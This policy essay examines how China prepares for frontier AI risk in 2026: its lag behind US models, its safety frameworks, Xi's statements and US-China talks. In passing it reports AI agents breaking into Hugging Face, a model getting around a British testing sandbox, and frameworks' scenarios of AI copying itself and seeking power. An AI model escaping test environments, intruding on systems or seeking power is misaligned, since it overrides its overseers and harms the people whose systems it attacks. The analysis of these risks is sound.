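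On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI works for a rival government, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch's.

A gap of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

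*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking and reports two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks covering separate skills, from beginner to expert level. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

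In the second, models had to carry out a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute's headline lag of four to seven months comes from these results, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the leading model even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

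Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) has the newest figures. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a similar index of cyber skills.

| Who measured | What | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models on many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models on many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, April 2026 | about 8 months |
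| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models on visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking only, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but it is based on past results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

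The figure also applies only to dangers that arise from Chinese models. If someone uses an American model to attack a Chinese power grid, the lag gives China no warning. If an American laboratory discovers a danger but keeps it secret, China may first learn of it from its own models.

### What could be ready in seven months

New chip capacity couldn't. Di, who is optimistic about Chinese chips, expects China to go on the offensive only "within the next five years".

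Electricity is less of an obstacle, because China already generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that although cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, it doesn't make up for the advanced chips and memory the country lacks.

Training people also takes longer than seven months. Liang Wenfeng thinks a young industry needs two or three years to train its workers. If training safety engineers takes two years and starts at the warning, and a dangerous capability reaches China seven months after the warning, Chinese laboratories would have the capability for 17 months before they had the staff to deal with it.

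Hiring experienced researchers back from America would be faster, but few return. Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at American ones.

Regulations are the exception. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release, and final ones within eight. About six months after Mythos appeared in April 2026, NDTV reported that officials had since issued guidelines on rogue AI agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would make companies monitor their models for malicious code. But the law was still a draft, and a rule against dangerous models is of limited use without people who can test whether a model is dangerous.

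In principle, Beijing could give itself more time after an American warning by telling Chinese laboratories to hold back, since a Chinese model poses no danger until a Chinese company builds it. Mint reports that Beijing instead responded to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.ai said it had done so. If that claim is even partly true, the warning shortened the time before the capability reached China.

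### Dangers at a distance

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem. They say they are still months or more behind and their own systems don't seem anywhere near that dangerous. Qian told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that people at American laboratories may well see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier.

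This is a sensible point about *p*, the chance that the danger arrives, but only over a very short planning period. With a lag of about seven months, whatever worries an American engineer this autumn could worry a Chinese one by next summer. A Chinese engineer who expects a long delay must believe that the gap is about to widen or that the Americans are mistaken about their own systems. Either could be true, but China's being behind is not evidence for either one.

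Some dangers may also have gone unnoticed because nobody tested for them. Qian added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of assessing AI's effects on society as American researchers do, and half of China's ten leading AI firms published no safety test results in the year to May 2026.

The danger from AI hacking is no longer distant. In a report listed on Epoch AI's page on open models in late October 2026, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, each for around $1,000. An attack like this needs only one click from the victim, and anyone can download the model. Skill at hacking doesn't show that loss of control, a different danger, is close.

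Z.ai's plans don't fit the argument that the danger is remote either. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. A company that thought the danger was remote would have little reason to promise so much money, although plans of this size often shrink and Tang had good reason to impress his staff.

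### The charge of fear marketing

Chinese media reports have called American warnings "fear marketing" meant to protect American companies' lead. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman described calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay asking for a slower pace and continued limits on chip sales to China. Qian quotes his view that pacing requires keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". His company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A Chinese official who reads all this could reasonably suspect that the warning serves American interests.

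But a warning can serve someone's interests and still be true. The British institute that reported the jumps in hacking ability has no model to sell, although a suspicious reader could object that Britain is an American ally. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over self-improving AI, which is unlikely to have been a marketing move. Prominent Chinese scientists have given similar warnings for years.

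Beijing's reaction to Mythos is probably the best evidence here. Officials would have had no reason to draft a cybercrime law if they thought the danger was invented. They seem to believe American claims about the capability but distrust American proposals for dealing with it. That position is consistent, and it is a reason to reject an American-led slowdown, but it doesn't justify delaying safety tests.

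Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a more careful version of the charge in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025). She argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. In her account, the American emphasis on frontier models makes American companies look indispensable, while Europe's emphasis on ethics suits its strength in regulation. She is more convincing because she applies this argument to China too, rather than only to other countries, and says that its talk of safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Yet she concludes that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

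A related belief is that the Communist Party could deal with a rogue AI. NDTV, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that many in China find the warnings hard to take seriously given the Party's control over technology. The authorities police the internet and locked down whole cities during the pandemic. On this view, they could respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting off the internet and arresting those responsible.

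Switching off the AI might work against a system in one Chinese data centre, but it wouldn't work against copies of an open model on computers abroad. It would also become more disruptive as the AI+ programme succeeds, because hospitals, factories and public services would have come to rely on the AI.

### Does execution deliver?

Cost is the best evidence that it does. At list prices, AISI paid about 85 dollars for one long run of its simulated cyberattack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, so the prices aren't for equal work. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost 12.50 dollars per task and DeepSeek cost 0.28 dollars.

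The cost advantage is smaller against American models designed to be cheap. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Even so, this is an improvement on an earlier evaluation, in which CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost, performance, security and adoption.

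Foreign users now find Chinese models good enough for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it in early 2025. By August 2026, they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

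The evidence from inside China is thinner. At Davos, Gong said that people at his university use about a thousand different AI agents, and Dowson Tong of Tencent said that the cost of using AI in China had fallen steadily for at least 18 months. The moderator, without naming a source, added that more than half of Chinese companies reported faster deployment. These figures measure activity and price, not how much more a factory or hospital produces, and Gong gave only targets for the national programme.

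*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) quotes several Chinese economists who have noticed the same problem. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares AI to the Solow paradox, in which companies invest heavily in a new technology but national productivity doesn't rise. The Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI, argued that much of the economic growth linked to AI came from investment rather than higher productivity. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production.

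These remarks date from before the models of 2026, so Sun in particular might judge differently now. Productivity may rise later, once firms have reorganised their work around the new tools. But supporters of frontier research ask for the same patience. If the benefits of deployment are also years away, the case for deployment as the safe, practical choice is much weaker.

Waste is a more immediate problem. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said there was no need for every province and city to build the same things, and warned of excess capacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, made the same complaint about local tax breaks and direct investment. Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, joined the AI push because its Party secretary said it couldn't be absent.

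In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a conference whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. A month later the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions, in which it told provinces to adapt the programme to local conditions but also set national adoption targets that every ambitious official would want to help meet. Chongqing set its target of 250 billion yuan a year after Xi's question. So officials still seem to have an incentive to duplicate projects, despite his criticism.

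Some complaints about waste concern the models themselves. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2023 that building one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of society's resources, and that developers should build many applications on top of a few models. Baidu had its own foundation model and would have benefited from fewer competitors. But Liang, who wants to pursue AGI, says much the same. Both camps can accept the complaint as a reason to put resources into fewer projects.

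### Chosen and forced waiting

A company may hold back because it thinks waiting is wise or because it has no chips. The two reasons look alike from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the company would do if it had more chips.

Moonshot would probably train bigger models if it had more compute. Zhang Yutong said at Davos that the company knew from the first day it didn't "have the luxury to just scale up the compute" and had to become more efficient instead. Liang also says DeepSeek has never had enough chips to find the limits of its methods. Their cheap, efficient models are good evidence of Chinese execution, but not of a preference for following. 01.AI, which stopped building foundation models, comes closer to having chosen to wait, though the cost of computing may have influenced that decision too.

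The state's position is partly chosen and partly imposed. The AI+ programme's emphasis on diffusion looks deliberate, while the chip shortage is mostly the result of American export controls. But Di points out that China officially rejected the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which he sees as a sign that a domestic supply chain is taking shape. If he is right, Beijing acted early on chips, giving up some computing power now to build its own chip industry sooner, and the laboratories have to wait on models as a result.

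Laboratories that look patient today but are waiting because they lack chips could begin much larger training runs soon after Chinese chip production improves, even if nobody changes their mind about AGI. That would surprise American planners who had mistaken the laboratories' restraint for a settled preference, and Chinese regulators who had counted on several more years to prepare.

The chip shortage is also a much better reason to delay work on capabilities than to delay work on risks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while the British institute's long cyberattack test cost 85 dollars a run with the most expensive model in its comparison.

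## How Beijing prepares for risks without slowing development

Chinese officials have written about the risk of losing control of frontier AI since 2024, without waiting for an accident in a Chinese laboratory. They have built standards and monitoring around that risk while pushing AI into every industry. In January 2026, CAICT, the testing institute under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which explained how safety and development should fit together. The report compared AI development to a flywheel in which innovation and application drive each other. The comparison includes no brake, but the report argued that growth would last only if developers embedded a "safety core" (安全内核) in the wheel.

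### The safety frameworks

The central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework's list of indirect risks included job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students becoming less creative because they rely on AI. The most extreme risk on the list was AI that copies itself, which the drafters would not rule out. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 worked more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

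Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. By the time it was released, companies had turned large models into agents, and small open-source models had made AI much easier to obtain.

The drafters also changed how they described loss of control. In version 2.0, according to CNA, an AI's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before the AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The drafters added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

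The leap is the more important change because it concerns speed. A regulator who expects abilities to grow steadily can tighten the rules as evidence accumulates, but a sudden leap may leave no time for that. Beijing's usual method of monitoring and responding would handle the danger the drafters described badly. They may have had recursive self-improvement in mind, though a leap could also come from a new training method or a much larger model.

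Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They see growing concern in its new roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that TC260 recognises weapons of mass destruction as a second route to catastrophe and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. The paper counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least billions of dollars of damage, which is consistent with the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan.

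### What binds companies

The framework is advice, and a developer that ignores it breaks no law. The table sorts the main measures by their legal force.

| Measure | Force | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | File public AI services with the CAC and control what they produce |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Official policy with no measurable threshold | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
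| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished, still in drafting | Meet minimum safety requirements |
| Cybercrime law | Draft | Monitor models for malicious code |
| Safety framework 2.0 (2025) | Advice | Consider a wide range of risks, including loss of control |
| Industry commitments and CAICT assessments | Voluntary | Test models and disclose results |

The May policy is the hardest to classify. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued it jointly and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA describes it as rules that require developers to act, while NDTV refers to guidelines, apparently the same document. The label may not matter much in practice, because a company told to "improve" its ability to stop a rogue agent can nearly always claim it has. The agencies also want users to know which decisions an agent makes on its own and to keep the final say. The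 mandatory standard could turn these aims into pass-or-fail product tests. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says the standard would be the world's first of its kind.

Chinese law regulates AI applications much more strictly than foundation models. For instance, it bans making AI avatars of people without their consent, Gulf News reports. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China still imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models.

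It is unclear how closely officials examine a model before its release. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said he didn't think regulators checked for hacking or biological capabilities. His colleague Irene Zhang agreed that the written rules don't require such tests, but she doubted that the CAC was unaware of what new models could do, since it is probably in close contact with the laboratories. Lily Ottinger's impression from Chinese researchers was that they make models exactly as safe as the law requires because they are short of compute. If she is right, informal contact with the CAC will do less than a legal requirement to make laboratories test for these capabilities.

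Beijing can hold products back. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, and released several major ones after the rules took effect that August. This slowed deployment without restricting research. A similar check before each open-weight release would prevent much of the possible harm from misuse without interrupting training. It wouldn't help with a model that escapes from its developer during testing.

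### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July 2026, Xi made safety one of four main themes and called AI "a trusted tool for humanity". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American institute that wants international limits on AI, also quotes him saying China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

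According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specifically in AI. He had raised it in January at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. She cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it isn't clear Xi was thinking of models with goals of their own. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) suggests he might have been, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

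Lu considers the placement significant because leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, often in a single catch-all phrase. She attributes the change to China's progress. Officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more attentive as the models approached the frontier. Eric Xu of Huawei later expected a similar pattern among developers, with concern following capability.

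Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, but she also expects more testing before release. Zakaria sees no contradiction in the official position because, in his reading, Beijing regards AI much as it regards the internet, as something to spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. That approach works if the main danger is a careless or malicious user, but much less well if the main danger is the model itself.

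Xi closed with an old saying, officially translated as "a man of wisdom adapts to changes, a man of knowledge acts ...". Zhang traced it to a record of court debates held in about 81 BC over the salt and iron industries. Its advice to adapt to events is closer to wait-and-see than to early action, but a closing quotation is weak evidence of policy.

### Chen Yixin's order of risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September 2026, in the same weeks that American researchers were warning of human extinction. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention extinction. Chen's first concern was social stability, which he said was threatened by deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to change what a population believes). His second was cyber threats, including easier theft of sensitive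 and personal information. His warning about Mythos and critical infrastructure also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called for stronger AI security nationwide.

One would expect this order from a minister whose job is to protect the Party's rule, so other ministries might choose a different one. The two dangers also overlap. Earlier that month Calif, a small security company in California, showed how a bug created with AI tools could take over a WeChat account in seconds. More than a billion people use WeChat to talk, pay and run businesses. An attacker could use the bug to steal private messages and then send a convincing fake to everyone the victim knows. WeChat's owner, Tencent, fixed the flaws quickly after Calif reported them.

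### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst". The translation affects how sudden the danger sounds but makes little difference to the warning about survival.

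Readers disagree about how much authority the article has. Matt Sheehan says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Another reading is that it gives the journal's own view and marks no change in policy. The commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, but now a journal read across the Party had printed the claim.

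For now the more cautious reading seems better supported. The day before Xi's Shanghai speech in July, *Qiushi* published an essay that Arcesati reads as treating human control mainly as the preservation of human judgement and power. The change in emphasis between that essay and the November article, within four months, is easier to explain if *Qiushi* is airing a discussion than if each article announces a decision. Three days after the November article, Xi spoke to Trump about "security risks" and human control, but the quotations that Chinese state media released don't mention survival. The same language in one of Xi's speeches, or a rule requiring a laboratory to act on it, would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

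### After Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, presented Beijing with a concrete AI capability to respond to. The main public steps over the next five months follow.

| 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Three agencies issue the policy on AI agents, and Xi and Trump agree to government talks on AI |
| June | Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the NDRC, says China will "strengthen prevention" and explore cooperation on AI oversight |
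| 7 July | Reuters reports that regulators are considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models |
| July | Xi speaks in Shanghai, and Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| By the end of August | The national vulnerability database lists a "backdoor" in Claude, and Alibaba bans its staff from using the model |
| 1 September | Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warns of frontier models that leave test environments and attack outside systems |
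| 13 September | Chen names Mythos as a risk to infrastructure |

Officials also drafted the cybercrime law and, according to Mint, pressed Chinese companies to match Mythos.

Some of this was foresight. TC260 had described self-copying AI well before any model showed hacking ability on this scale. Three agencies probably needed more than a few weeks to agree on the May policy, so they may have begun it before Mythos appeared. Officials could respond faster because the concepts already existed.

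But most of the specific steps look like reactions. Wang's warning closely matches events of the previous two months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox. Tse says the subject became a higher priority for Beijing because of recent jumps in capability, incidents that acted as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development. Reacting to warning shots is sensible when they come early and do little damage, and in this case most of the damage happened abroad.

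The clearest gap was in oversight of what Chinese laboratories could release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 after Mythos with no visible scrutiny, and that the later release of Kimi K3 had none either. Ottinger suggested that the Chinese state was calm because it has long collected "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's maker, and may have seen a model that finds them as more of the same. Zhang was less reassured because Chinese government systems are frequently hacked.

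That July, four ChinaTalk writers forecast how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model to match Mythos. Jordan Schneider gave a 65% chance to a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first, and Zakaria and Ottinger each gave it 45%. Zhang thought it more likely that the state would keep the model for itself. Schneider put the third possibility, an ordinary open release, at 20%, Zakaria at 45% and Ottinger at 35%.

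The ordinary release has come closest to what happened. Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos, and by October anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to build working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai may have been exaggerating, or the CAC may have reviewed GLM-5.3 privately and judged it safe enough. Either way, a stricter rule introduced now can cover only later models.

### Refusing to slow down

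When the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, the state newspaper *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" and compared it to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* accepted that the danger exists but objected to who would write the rules, arguing that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that China fears "security" may become a tool to restrict its technology.

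Beijing also gave up very little by refusing, because Washington didn't want a slowdown either. When asked about the companies' proposal, Trump said the United States was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way". Neither government had offered a mutual pause.

Diplomatic talks do not slow AI development. China and the United States had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, but Trump and Xi agreed to start one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The last notable agreement was in 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

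In September the United States and China added a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. The White House said that their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry was more reserved. It said that it "respects" the switch and "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*), which falls short of adopting the term itself.

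Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the best case for the channel in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). If an American AI agent malfunctioned and disabled part of a Chinese power network, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. If they guessed wrong, they could retaliate for an accident. A call from Washington could prevent that if Beijing believed it. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller system later.

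She also criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda or specific aims. As a result, Americans have largely decided what people expect the talks to cover. She advises both sides to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting.

### Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told the other leaders in a speech on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Officials were due to settle the details of the incident channel the same day.

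The two governments described the meeting differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes most of the trip's results as agreements to keep talking.

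China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The statement repeats his Shanghai speech almost word for word and does not mention military operations. jacquesthibs notes that the foreign ministry's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

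Bessent's version would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear launches to every major military operation. Such a large commitment would normally appear in both countries' records, so for now it is safer to treat his version as an American account of what Xi accepted. The two versions don't contradict each other, since keeping AI under human control could include keeping people in charge of military decisions. But neither version defines a "major" operation or includes a way to verify that a person made the decision.

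### Cheap steps and missing preparations

The cheap parts of Beijing's approach are easy to justify under the planning rule. Suppose an incident channel costs 1 to set up, a late response costs 10, and a crisis that grows out of a misread accident costs a further 500. Even with a 90% chance of failing when needed, the channel is worth building if such an accident has more than about a 2% chance of happening. The frameworks are justified for similar reasons. They cost little to write, and TC260 showed in 2025 that it could revise its text within a year.

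These steps can't replace preparations that take longer than the available warning time. The earlier estimate of about seven months' warning covers only dangers that reach China through its own models.

| Preparation | Cost and reversibility | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and public warnings | Cheap, easy to revise | In place |
| Talks and an incident channel | Cheap, either side can leave | Agreed in principle |
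| Mandatory standard for agents | Moderate, possible to amend | In drafting |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Cheap to run, slow to staff | No known legal duty |
| Repair of weak networks | Expensive and slow, useful in any case | Uneven |
| Emergency plan for an AI disaster | Cheap to write, slow to rehearse | Leaders have asked for one |

Fixing network security is the safest of the expensive preparations because the work is almost certain to be useful. Power companies and banks need secure systems whether the attacker is a person, an American AI model or a Chinese one. ChinaTalk describes the cybersecurity of Chinese state-owned companies as notoriously poor, so there is a lot to fix.

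The emergency plan has been slow to appear. The Politburo called for risk warning and emergency response systems at its April 2025 study session, and Xi asked for them again fifteen months later, though he may have been endorsing work already under way. A usable plan would have to settle who can order a data centre to shut down, how hospitals and factories would manage without the AI they now depend on, and what to do about copies of a model running abroad, and officials would then have to practise it.

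Testing models before release could help the most, but it requires experts, most of whom the state doesn't employ. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities know the most about frontier risks, while the government has the power to act on them. Ottinger adds that everyone with the technical skill to brief Chinese leaders also has a stake in the AI race. An official deciding whether to block the next GLM or Kimi release would therefore depend on advice from its developer, a competitor, or a scientist who may need funding from one of them.

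## The argument that direction matters more than execution

Most of what Beijing does about AI, from adoption targets to safety standards, carries out a course its leaders have already chosen. Some people in Chinese AI worry more about how the country chooses its course. Laid out in full, the worry becomes an argument with five steps:

1. Execution is worth only as much as the goal it serves.
2. Good execution spreads, and rivals can copy it.
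3. The leader in AI gained its lead by choosing a research direction early.
4. China executes well but seldom chooses new directions.
5. So better thinking at the top would gain China more than better execution.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have made all of it in one place. Its parts come mostly from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. There, Yao Shunyu of Tencent described China's habits much as the list does, and the moderator, Li Guangmi, credited OpenAI with AI's last two big changes of direction. No speaker concluded that better thinking at the top would help China most.

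### Goals and execution

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, gave the summit an example of hard work on a poor goal. In 2023 Zhipu rushed to put a chatbot online. By the time it launched, around August or September, about a dozen large models were already on the Chinese market, and none attracted as many users as expected. According to Geopolitechs, Tang concluded that chat alone didn't solve people's problems. After intense internal debate at the start of 2025, the company chose to focus on coding instead, which he says was the right decision.

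His example is imperfect because Chinese companies held back their chatbots that year while the CAC finished its rules. But few people would dispute the general point that good work on a useless goal is wasted.

Direction matters more than execution only if the goals available in AI differ in worth by a larger factor than teams differ in how much they achieve. A supporter of the argument has to show that they do. Suppose a project's value is the worth of its goal multiplied by the share of the goal the team achieves. If goals are worth either 10 or 100, and teams achieve between 50% and 90% of them, a better goal can multiply the value by ten and better execution by less than two. If goals are worth either 90 or 100, and teams achieve between 10% and 90% of them, better execution can multiply the value by nine and a better goal by only about 1.1.

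The planning rule gives a similar answer. Better direction lowers *q*, the chance that early work goes wrong, and better execution lowers *c*, the cost of the work. In the starting case, with a 50% chance that the capability arrives, preparing has an expected cost of 22.5. Halving *q* saves 6.25 and halving *c* saves 5, so the two improvements have similar value. If the loss from delay is 90 instead of 40, halving *q* saves 12.5, while halving *c* still saves 5. People therefore have a good reason to care most about direction if they think a late start would be disastrous, but not if they think China can catch up later.

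### What rivals can copy

In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao says that whenever someone discovers something, China can replicate it very quickly. His example is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He calls it very hard, but says Chinese teams were confident of working it out within months once others had proved it possible. In his account, Chinese teams get the direction from the US but have to supply the execution themselves. That is close to the opposite of saying that rivals can easily copy good execution, a claim no speaker at the summit made.

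Research on economic growth also suggests that new directions spread easily between countries. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites an estimate that 93% of total factor productivity gains in rich countries (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) came from knowledge that originated abroad. He adds that countries find it hard to absorb an innovation without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed it. Li Hang of ByteDance made the same distinction in 2024 between public principles and engineering that each team has to master for itself.

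Some kinds of execution do spread, since other developers can use an efficient training method once it is published. Factories, experienced engineers and loyal users are much harder to copy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which bring in more users. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. An American company can download Qwen for free, but doing so doesn't give it Alibaba's position at the centre of that activity.

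If directions spread in months and the ability to execute takes years to build, the argument's second step is nearly backwards. A laboratory that finds the right direction gets a head start of perhaps seven months, going by the measured lag between American and Chinese models. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects even a lead in superintelligence to be short. In his 2025 letter, which the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes, he says that Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely, and that America couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Such a short head start matters a great deal only if the leader can use it to do something irreversible.

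### OpenAI's early choice

At the summit, Li Guangmi said that OpenAI had driven two "paradigm shifts", apparently meaning very large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. He asked Yao which company would probably lead any new paradigm that emerged in 2027. Yao chose OpenAI, his former employer, although he thought commercial pressure had weakened its ability to innovate.

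The best evidence for this step is OpenAI's rivalry with Google. Google invented the transformer and had far more money, chips and staff, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, after several years of training ever larger transformers on text. An early choice of direction can explain this, but resources can't.

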